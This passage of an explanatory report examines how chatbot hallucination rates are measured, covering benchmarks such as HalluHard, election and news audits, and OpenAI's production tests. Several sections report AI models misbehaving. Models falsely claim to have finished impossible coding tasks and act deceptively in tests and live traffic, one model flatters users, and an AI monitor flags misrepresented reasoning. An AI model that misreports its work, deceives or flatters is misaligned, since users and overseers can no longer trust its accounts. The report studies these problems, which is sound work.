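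Many of the failures may not be false statements either. Under the judge's instructions for law, a real court case with the wrong year or page number counts as a faulty reference, and a claim the source only partly supports counts as unsupported. The instructions for research and medicine are similar. Such strict rules make sense for a lawyer who has to file the citation, but they mean that the 30% is not the share of Opus's claims that are untrue.

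The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of judgements about references but only 87.9% of those about content, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If the judge is wrong about 12% of claims, and all its mistakes are in the same direction, a measured rate of 29.5% could come from a true rate as low as 17% or as high as 42%. That would still leave a large gap between Opus with and without search on research questions. The students checked only research answers, so the judge may be more or less accurate in other fields.

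### What web search changes

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by 29%. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus's rate in programming were slightly higher with search, but these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference, whether invented or wrongly cited, from 38.6% to 7.0%, a relative drop of 82%. The share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, which is a larger drop in percentage points but a smaller relative one, at 65%.

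The two kinds of failure overlap heavily, because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper has nothing to support it. Subtracting the faulty references from the overall rate leaves the claims that correctly cite a real source that doesn't support them. These made up 45% of Opus's claims without search and 23% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share only fell from 47% to 46%, so nearly all of its improvement came from fewer faulty references.

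Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so the models may have cited papers they had not read in full. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT cited more research papers.

Users who check only whether a source exists will catch only a minority of the errors. With search on, among claims that correctly cited a real paper, about a quarter of Opus's and about half of GPT-5.2's failed when the judge compared them with the paper's text.

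Without search, a model has to give precise citations from memory and will often get them wrong. Few people who need citations would turn search off, so the rates with search better reflect how someone would use a chatbot for research.

### Later turns and little-known subjects

In law, research and medicine, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each answer is based on the whole conversation. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. For Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 did, so direct repetition can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also be harder, for example because they ask for more detail, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

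In programming, error rates fell in later turns. The conversations typically started with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invented code.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of little-known subjects separately, with 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting shown at a local gallery or the identifier of a paper with six citations. Others were about paintings and papers the researchers had made up. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones.

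Their explanation is that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile but too few to make it reliable, while an invented item leaves none. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess when they have some chance of being right. It also means that a test that asks only about fictional things could make a model look more cautious than it is.

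The programming results show the same pattern. Almost every model made the fewest errors in Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 21% in Python and 42% in Elixir, a much less common language.

### One model on four tests

Results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, show how much figures can differ between hallucination tests. The settings were not identical, and the LongFact figure is for the whole GPT-5 family.

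| Test | Task | Web search | Result | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long answers on well-documented topics | Off | About 1% | False claims |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | On | 4.9% | Questions answered wrongly or not at all |
| HalluHard | Long answers with citations, over three turns | Off | 65% | Failed claims, or failed replies in programming |
| AA-Omniscience | Short questions for experts | Off | 81% | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly |

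GPT-5 without search had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact and about 65% on HalluHard, although both tests call for long answers. One reason is that LongFact covers topics with plenty of material online, whereas HalluHard deliberately includes obscure ones. The tests also differ in their standard of proof. SAFE, the usual judge for LongFact, looks for support in the short snippets that a search engine returns. HalluHard requires the model to cite the right source, and its judge checks the claim against that source's text, so a true statement with a bad citation would pass on LongFact but fail on HalluHard. HalluHard's follow-up questions probably also raise its rate, but no one has measured how much each difference contributes.

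SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience report different rates partly because they use different denominators. But even as a share of all questions, GPT-5's wrong answers were about 49% on AA-Omniscience and at most 4.9% on SimpleQA, still a tenfold gap. The rest of the gap comes from AA-Omniscience having harder questions and allowing no search, though we can't tell from these results which matters more.

None of the four tests covers false reports of a model's own actions. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found such reports in a later model. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

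### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. SimpleQA is vulnerable to this because its answer key is public, and a model with search on could in principle find the key during the test. Older sets such as TruthfulQA (817 questions, many about common misconceptions) are vulnerable too. Alansari and Luqman translated some TruthfulQA questions into Arabic for HalluScore, so models may already have been trained on the English originals. They also added questions that they had not tried on any model, partly to reduce this risk.

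HalluHard is also public, but it would be harder to memorise because it has no fixed answers and its follow-up questions depend on what the model has just written. A developer could still train a model on its opening questions.

Direct evidence of leakage is hard to get from scores alone. The Decoder noted that two open Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 Thinking, did badly on HalluHard although they compete with top models elsewhere, and suggested that their developers had optimised them for benchmarks. That is possible, but the models might also know less about obscure subjects.

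### Which comparisons are sound

A comparison between two models is most reliable when one tester has run both on the same version of a test, with the same judge, tools and settings, at about the same time. Even then, it only shows which model did better under those conditions. On HalluHard without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a lower average error rate than Opus 4.5, 53.8% against 60.0%. With search, Opus had the lower rate, 30.2% against 38.2%. Both averages are a poor guide for someone who wants help with programming, because GPT-5.2 with search made errors in about half as many programming replies as Opus did.

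The reasoning effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Fan and colleagues used each developer's default, which was high for Opus and medium for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On law questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% throughout. Default settings are reasonable for comparing products as most people use them, but they do not show how well each model can do.

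HalluHard's figures are also limited by its sample size. It has up to 1,500 claims per field, but in law, research and medicine they come from only 100 conversations, and claims from the same conversation may well be right or wrong together. At an error rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all the claims were independent, and 9 if every conversation were either entirely right or entirely wrong. With search on, Opus's lead of 23 points on research questions is too large to be chance even with the wider margin, but its lead of 2.6 points in law could be chance even if all the claims were independent. The two models also received different follow-up questions, because the questions depended on their earlier answers.

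Dates matter even for figures from a single company's test. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the hallucination rates had changed within hours, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was about 3 times Astra's in the earlier version and nearly 5 times in the later one. Someone who took Sol's figure from the earlier version and Astra's from the later one would get a ratio of about 6.

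Readers can't rank two models by comparing their rates on different tests. A model with a 2% rate on Vectara's summary test might well do worse than one with a 30% rate on HalluHard if both were run on the same test. Comparing a model that can search with one that can't doesn't show which model is better either, though it may help someone choose between two products set up that way.

HalluHard's published rates are becoming outdated. The models in the paper came out between August and December 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Within that period, the average hallucination rate without extended reasoning fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. Fan and colleagues expect unsupported citations to become less common as models get better at finding and reading sources. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones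 keep appearing.

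## Outside audits of consumer chatbots

In an audit, outsiders ask a chatbot questions they have chosen, using the same product as the public, and people or a judge model grade the replies. Fact-checkers, broadcasters, academics and campaign groups have audited chatbots on news, health and voting, where a wrong answer can cause harm. An audit is closer to everyday use than a test of the model alone. But because the auditors choose the questions, measuring the error rate in ordinary use requires a sample of users' own conversations.

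### The product or the developer interface

In many studies that the press treats as audits, researchers send some or all of their questions through the developer interface, because software can then submit thousands of questions and save the replies. Companies often object that the public doesn't use this interface.

In early 2024, AI Democracy Projects and the news outlet Proof News had more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics test five models with 26 questions a voter might ask. The testers judged more than half of all answers inaccurate, and 65% of those from Google's Gemini, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Google replied that the testers had reached Gemini through a third-party service rather than its app. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they concerned Llama 2, a model for developers. According to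 CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta also said that it had tried the same prompts in its consumer product and that most replies directed users to information from state election authorities. Meta ran this check itself, but the result is a plausible example of how the system around a model can change its answers.

Anthropic made a similar objection in 2026 to an audit by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the broadcaster some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG had used the developer interface for part of the work. IFPG replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's answers through the interface and the website comparable.

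Claude shows users who ask about elections a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). The banner is separate from the generated text, so a grader who looks only at the text would give the same mark with or without it. But a voter who saw a wrong deadline in the text could use the banner to check it.

### Answers that change from day to day

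Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, whereas most audits ask each question once. It published the results in October. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

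Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK. Others presented old information as current:

- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.
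- Several chatbots gave an asylum support rate of £8.86 a week, which had gone up to £9.95 in June 2025.
- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several correctly said 2025 on some days, when the women's team won the European Championship, and 2022 on others.

One error came from a calculation. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

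Repeating an audit daily can separate two kinds of unreliability that look the same in a one-day audit. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, while another has a 10% chance of getting any given question wrong on any day. Both have an expected error rate of 10%. Asking the same questions the next day will often expose the second chatbot's mistakes, but the first will repeat its wrong answers, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

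A chatbot that answered all 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 replies, but they would cover only 22 questions. Readers can learn a lot from the repetition about how each answer varies, but little about how the chatbot handles other subjects.

Some of the variation comes from changes on the web. In late October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI tools about an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, all repeated it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* recounts that when the news agency tried again, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Google said its systems had quickly updated, and Microsoft said little reliable information was available when the tools were first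 asked. If these explanations are right, the result depended on the date of the test. But a published correction doesn't always fix the answer. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about them.

### Emerging news and flawed questions

In the largest audit of chatbots on breaking news, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions each between 9 and 22 February 2026. Every day, they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC regional services, asking about details in that day's articles such as exact figures, places and named sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by two of the researchers, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, reports 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600, or about 12%. The most accurate chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6%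 of its questions correctly.

The average doesn't show how much accuracy varied by language. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the regional services but 79.3% for the Hindi one, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Suzgun and Zou attribute this to search, since the models read Hindi fluently. When a chatbot failed to find the Hindi article, it often answered from an English source on the same broad topic. For example, the chatbots were asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

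That example also shows a weakness of the test. The answer key is the figure in one BBC article, so the test marks a chatbot wrong for accurately reporting a different published figure. Answers drawn from a different source made up 32.7% of all errors, and failures to find relevant material made up another 38.8%.

The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages, which puts companies that comply at a disadvantage. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its replies, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Some of the differences in accuracy may therefore reflect how companies treat publishers' restrictions. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed searches towards English sources.

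The multiple-choice format inflates the chatbots' scores. When the researchers asked for free-form answers in a parallel check, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points, though the ranking stayed the same. A chatbot that scored 90% on multiple choice might be right about 73% of the time when it has to produce the answer itself, as users normally ask it to.

Scores fell much further when the questions contained an error. Over four days, the researchers altered one fact in each of the 25 daily US and Canadian questions, about 100 in all, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, a gap far too wide to be chance even with so few questions.

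The chatbots that spotted more false premises did not always answer more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok flagged 59% but often found the correct facts anyway. Gemini would therefore rank above Grok if an audit counted missed premises as failures, but Grok would rank first if it counted wrong answers instead.

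NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time on average, so the earlier results do not mean that chatbots usually fall for false premises. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A propaganda claim that people are already disputing is probably easier to recognise than a small error in an otherwise accurate question.

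NPR also compared the chatbots with traditional search results. The chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while AI summaries on search pages did so more often. An audit without such a comparison can show that chatbots make mistakes, but not whether people would be better informed without them.

### What auditors count as a problem

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC reported that 45% of AI assistants' replies about the news had at least one significant problem. Journalists from 22 public-service media organisations in 18 countries assessed replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The study, published in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), followed up earlier BBC research to see whether the assistants had improved and whether the problems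 were isolated. Problems appeared in every language, territory and product.

The 45% figure counts replies with any significant problem, including a missing or misleading source, so the share with factual errors may be much lower. The industry analyst Bersin (2025) soon presented it as a rate of wrong answers in *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers*. The study was broad enough to be good evidence that the problems were widespread in 2025, but it doesn't show how often the same brands fail now, because the companies have replaced the models behind them.

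The same caution applies to a 2026 study in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. It used 50 medical questions and classed about half of the chatbots' replies as problematic, a broader category than false. Fifty questions also cover little of medicine. Even if they were drawn at random, with one reply to each, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Putting the same questions to more chatbots would produce more replies without covering any more of medicine. If auditors choose subjects that attract misinformation, or word their questions to invite bad advice, the rate applies to those conditions and will probably be higher than for routine questions. Such a study can still reveal dangerous answers, but how often they harm anyone depends on what people do with the advice.

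### Why the election audits disagree

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, at least five organisations published error rates for chatbots' answers about voting and politics. The rates ranged from 0% to almost 40%.

States United, a pro-democracy group, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview twice. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on election rules in ten states. It was published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked chatbots about election conspiracy theories. IFPG used real questions from voters on subjects from voting rules to candidates' backgrounds. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published one study in May and another shortly before the vote.

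| Audit | When | Products | What counted | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Tested Sept–Oct 2025 | Google AI; ChatGPT | Any verifiable error | 6.9%; 8.2% |
| States United, second round | Tested Jan–Feb 2026 | Google AI; ChatGPT | Any verifiable error | 0% |
| Forum AI, first study | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
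| de la Fuente and colleagues | Tested June 2026 | Six models | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Brennan Center | Published Aug 2026 | Major chatbots | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| IFPG | Tested Oct 2026 | Seven products | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Forum AI, second study | Published Nov 2026 | Eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

The rates differ partly because the audits define failure differently. The 29% that de la Fuente and colleagues report is for English replies to ordinary voter questions. More than half of the replies counted in that figure had a correct core answer but left out something a voter might need, such as a required step. Only 12% of replies were outdated or inaccurate, and about 6% were inaccurate for reasons other than being out of date. IFPG's rate rises from 5.1% to 10.9% when it includes misleading claims.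 In Forum AI's first study, the failure rate on election questions rises from 36% to 90% when bias and poor choice of sources also count, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

The 0% in States United's second round also depends on its definition, under which a reply passed if its verifiable claims were true, even if it left out most of what the voter needed. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races. Partway through the round, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions and showed only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 replies were such lists, which contain hardly any claims that could be wrong.

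Finding no errors doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.7%, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.993^402) of seeing no errors in 402 independent replies. The second round also covered three states instead of six and a wider set of questions, so the change in the test could explain some of the improvement since the first round. States United presents the result as real progress, but limited to the questions, states and weeks it tested.

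Results within a single audit depend on which questions are asked and in what language. IFPG found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote, compared with clear errors in 5.1% of answers across all subjects, though the first category is somewhat broader. In 5.9% of the answers about how to vote, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, and they warn against reading their results as a national average. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete replies fell from 71% to 55%.

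The Brennan Center's rate comes from unusual conversations in which testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, quotes the Brennan Center's report as finding that every chatbot disputed every theory, but that one reply in three contained a factual error. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) gives the exact share as 32.5% and reports citation problems in 34.7% of replies, possibly including some of the same ones. A chatbot can therefore get a detail wrong while rejecting a false theory. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that leading questions rarely got models to endorse disputed claims, and that no model did so in more than 4% of its English replies.

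An average also depends on which products it includes. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors in IFPG's audit. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the average error rate was about 13% for those two and about 1.8% for the other five. Leaving out Claude and Copilot would then have cut the headline rate by almost two thirds. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved how Copilot handles election questions and was still refining it.

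Products also changed between the tests. De la Fuente and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June. OpenAI later announced that ChatGPT would use voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, starting in the autumn, according to anchorchange's *voters are using ai to fact check*. An audit in October could therefore have tested a better-informed product under the same name. The delay between testing and publication can be much longer. In October 2026, WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* discussed an error rate of nearly 10% for ChatGPT, based on 107 replies collected on a single day in October 2024. The model was GPT-4o mini, and its errors that day included treating Joe Biden as still in the presidential race.

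Grading may explain some of the remaining gap. Forum AI and IFPG both report the share of replies with at least one factual error as their headline rate, yet Forum AI's later figure is more than seven times IFPG's. IFPG counts only clear errors, and a grader who is stricter or checks more claims will find more. If 1% of claims are false, checking 5 independent claims per reply would fail about 5% of replies, and checking 48 would fail about 38%. The number of claims could also explain Forum AI's finding in May that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors, since such answers may make more claims.

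There is too little information to say how much of the gap comes from grading. In the May study, Forum AI graded answers with its own AI model, built with advice from subject experts. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method for the later study. Anthropic responded to the May study by asking to review the underlying data. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, fairly complains that AI companies are grading their own homework. But her company is in the business of evaluating models, and readers need to see its questions and marking for the same reason.

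De la Fuente and colleagues give much more detail. After an AI model had flagged possible errors, seven analysts graded the replies to ordinary questions by hand against answers prepared from official sources. Two important limits are that the researchers sent questions to five of the six models through the developer interface, with web search on, and asked each question only once. Of each model's 150 English replies to ordinary questions, 89% were accurate and complete for GPT-5.5, 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is too large for that.

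IFPG also found ChatGPT more reliable than Claude on voting rules. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. The two audits used different questions and definitions, so their agreement is better evidence than either error rate alone. But both relied at least partly on the developer interface, so if Anthropic is right that its safeguards were missing there, both audits could have the same bias.

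## Counting errors in real conversations

Few organisations have enough of users' own conversations to estimate how often a chatbot gives false answers in ordinary use.

### What an estimate requires

The evaluator would start with a random sample of production traffic from a stated period. They must choose whether to sample conversations or individual replies, because sampling replies gives more weight to people who have long chats.

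Anyone counting errors also needs a rule for what counts as a checkable claim. Poems and gift ideas may not contain any. If 60% of replies contain a checkable claim and 3% of those replies are wrong, the error rate is 3% of checkable replies but 1.8% of all replies. The rule must also define where one claim ends and the next begins. "Paris, the capital of France, has five million inhabitants" could count as one false claim, or as one true claim and one false claim. Some claims can't be checked from the log alone, such as advice about a contract that the user described but didn't upload.

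Finally, the evaluator needs a judge whose own error rates have been measured on similar conversations, because when chatbot errors are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them.

Chatbot developers hold the conversation logs but publish little from them, partly because people tell chatbots about their health, families and work. Developers presumably also have commercial reasons for keeping the conversations and error rates private. Outside researchers mostly use public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which each have about a million conversations. People who know that researchers may publish their chats might ask different questions from other users.

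### AuthenHallu

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had people check every reply in 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The resulting dataset, AuthenHallu, has two question-answer pairs per conversation, or 800 in total. The checkers found hallucinations in 251 pairs (31.4%) and 163 conversations (40.8%). If hallucinations had been independent, about 53% of conversations would have had at least one. Instead they clustered, and 88 conversations had two hallucinated answers while 75 had one.

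The paper came out in October 2025, but the conversations took place between April and August 2023. The abstract presents the 31.4% figure as a reflection of everyday use and doesn't mention those dates, so readers could easily mistake it for a current rate. The conversations involve 25 models, but 45.75% of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. Only five (1.25%) are with GPT-4. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the figure about how often today's chatbots make mistakes.

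It isn't a random sample of 2023 traffic either. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and removed unsafe ones. They also removed conversations with redacted details such as names, which probably excluded many questions about particular people. That left about 48,000 of the million conversations. They sorted these by topic, dropped topics that were mainly about stories or code, and took the most typical conversations from each of the remaining 24. These choices could have raised or lowered the rate, and the paper has no unfiltered sample for comparison.

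The overall hallucination rate depends heavily on the mix of topics. The rate was 60% for maths and for dates, but zero for six topics, including jokes and greetings. These rates are rough because there were only 17 conversations per topic on average.

Ren and colleagues also define hallucination broadly. In 85 of the 251 cases, the reply conflicted with the user's input, for example by introducing a subject when the user had asked for instructions. Such replies can be useless without being false, and excluding them all would lower the rate to about 21%.

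Even people found the marking hard. Three checkers marked the same 200 conversations and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then marked the other 200 alone.

The researchers tried six models as judges. The best, Qwen-3-32B, correctly flagged 162 of the 251 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 94 of the 549 sound replies. Its verdicts would have given a hallucination rate of 32.0%, close to the true 31.4%, because the false alarms roughly cancelled out the 89 misses. With the same error rates, its verdicts would give a rate of about 18% for a chatbot that hallucinated in only 1% of replies.

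### OpenAI's production-like tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains how the company measured error rates on prompts that it describes as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI ran its models on the prompts, and a judge model with web access looked for factual errors in the replies. OpenAI published both the share of claims with any error, minor or major, and the share of replies with at least one major error.

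OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results from August 2025, with web search on. The news site Aigazine gives a second set of results, apparently also with search on, for December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

| Model | Results from | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 12.9% | 20.6% |
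| o3 | August 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, fast version | August 2025 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025, via Aigazine | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025, via Aigazine | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025, via Aigazine | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 0.8% and 5.8% figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking are second-hand, from Aigazine, and do not appear in the text of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI reports there that the model did as well as its predecessors or slightly better, and that with search turned on, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance. These results are consistent with Aigazine's figures but do not confirm them.

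In its launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that replies with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1 Thinking, with search on and reasoning effort at maximum. Aigazine's figures imply a 34% drop, from 8.8% to 5.8%. This drop can seem slight when described as 3 percentage points and large when described as a third.

Results without search are harder to interpret. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats error rates reported by Mashable, apparently measured with search off: 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of claims or of replies. If they are shares of replies with a major error, search nearly halved GPT-5.2's rate.

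The August and December results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both, but in December its error rate per claim was about 75% lower, while its rate of replies with a major error was about 50% higher. OpenAI must have changed something, such as the prompts, the judge, the model version or the way it splits replies into claims. Most of the drop from 4.5% for GPT-5 to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 comes from this change rather than from the newer model.

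The rate of major errors also leaves out many smaller ones. In August, GPT-5 Thinking's replies contained about 7.5 claims on average, and 4.5% of claims were wrong, which works out to roughly one wrong claim for every three replies. Fewer than one reply in 20 had a major error, so most of the wrong claims were probably minor. Up to about a third of replies could have contained an error of some kind.

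The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. People who independently checked the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to be right about errors that people had missed. That is plausible, since the judge can search the web quickly, but OpenAI reports only an overall agreement rate. Correcting a measured rate of 4.5% requires the judge's separate false-positive and true-positive rates.

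Despite these problems, the tests are much closer to ordinary use than most. In the same August card, GPT-5 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA without web search, nearly nine times its rate per claim on the ChatGPT-like prompts with search.

### Measurements on live traffic

OpenAI has also measured deception in live traffic during A/B tests, in which some users get a new model and others the old one. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations and making false claims about what tools the model used. GPT-5.2's system card reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. An AI monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged replies that misrepresented it.

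This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a production rate for hallucinations, but it measures deception, so it leaves out honest mistakes such as giving the wrong date for a battle. Because the rate is only 1.6%, the monitor's false alarms could also make up much of it.

In tests designed to provoke deception, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more deceptive than GPT-5.1 Thinking. It was deceptive in 25.6% of impossible coding tasks, up from 17.6% for the older model, and in 88.8% of cases where a question referred to a missing image and demanded a strict answer format, up from 34.3%. Someone who looked only at these tests would have expected the new model to be more deceptive in ordinary use too, but it was less deceptive there.

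A fixed test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, did predict the drop in real conversations. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on the test, which used messages resembling those from real users. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI published only the relative drop for real conversations, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after.

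### Conversations that users flagged

The GPT-5.2 card appears to be the last to report hallucination rates on representative prompts. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead tested hallucinations on cases flagged by users, and it did the same for GPT-6 Astra in September. It may have switched because low error rates on ordinary prompts leave little room to show progress.

To test Astra, OpenAI took de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It ran Astra on them and measured how often the reply contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

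OpenAI warns that these rates are likely to be much higher than the rate in production. If users flag 1 conversation in 1,000, the test covers only that unusual 0.1%.

The test also misses errors that users don't notice. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar disease is less likely than a doctor to spot a false statement, and more likely to be harmed by it. Some users will flag correct answers they dislike.

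Choosing conversations in which an earlier model failed can bias a comparison in favour of the new one. Suppose two models are equally reliable, and each gives 100 wrong answers in the same 10,000 conversations. For each model, 50 errors come from fixed gaps in its knowledge and recur every time, while the other 50 are bad luck and rarely recur. A tester collects the old model's 100 errors and runs both models on those conversations again:

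- The old model gets about 50 wrong, because its fixed gaps are still there.
- The new model shares 20 of those gaps, so it gets about 20 wrong.

The new model seems to make 60% fewer errors although it is no more reliable. If the tester had collected the new model's errors instead, the old model would have looked better by the same amount.

The size of this bias in Astra's results depends on which models wrote the flagged replies, which OpenAI describes only as its prior models. If many of the replies came from Sol, the comparison favours Astra. If they came from models older than both, the bias is probably smaller, though Sol may share more of those models' gaps. The rate of repeated errors is especially prone to this bias because an earlier model made all of them. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expects older models to do worse because the attacks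 were designed to work on them.

Astra's improvement probably isn't entirely an artefact, because Artificial Analysis, which doesn't use ChatGPT complaints, also found that Astra gave far fewer wrong answers than Sol.

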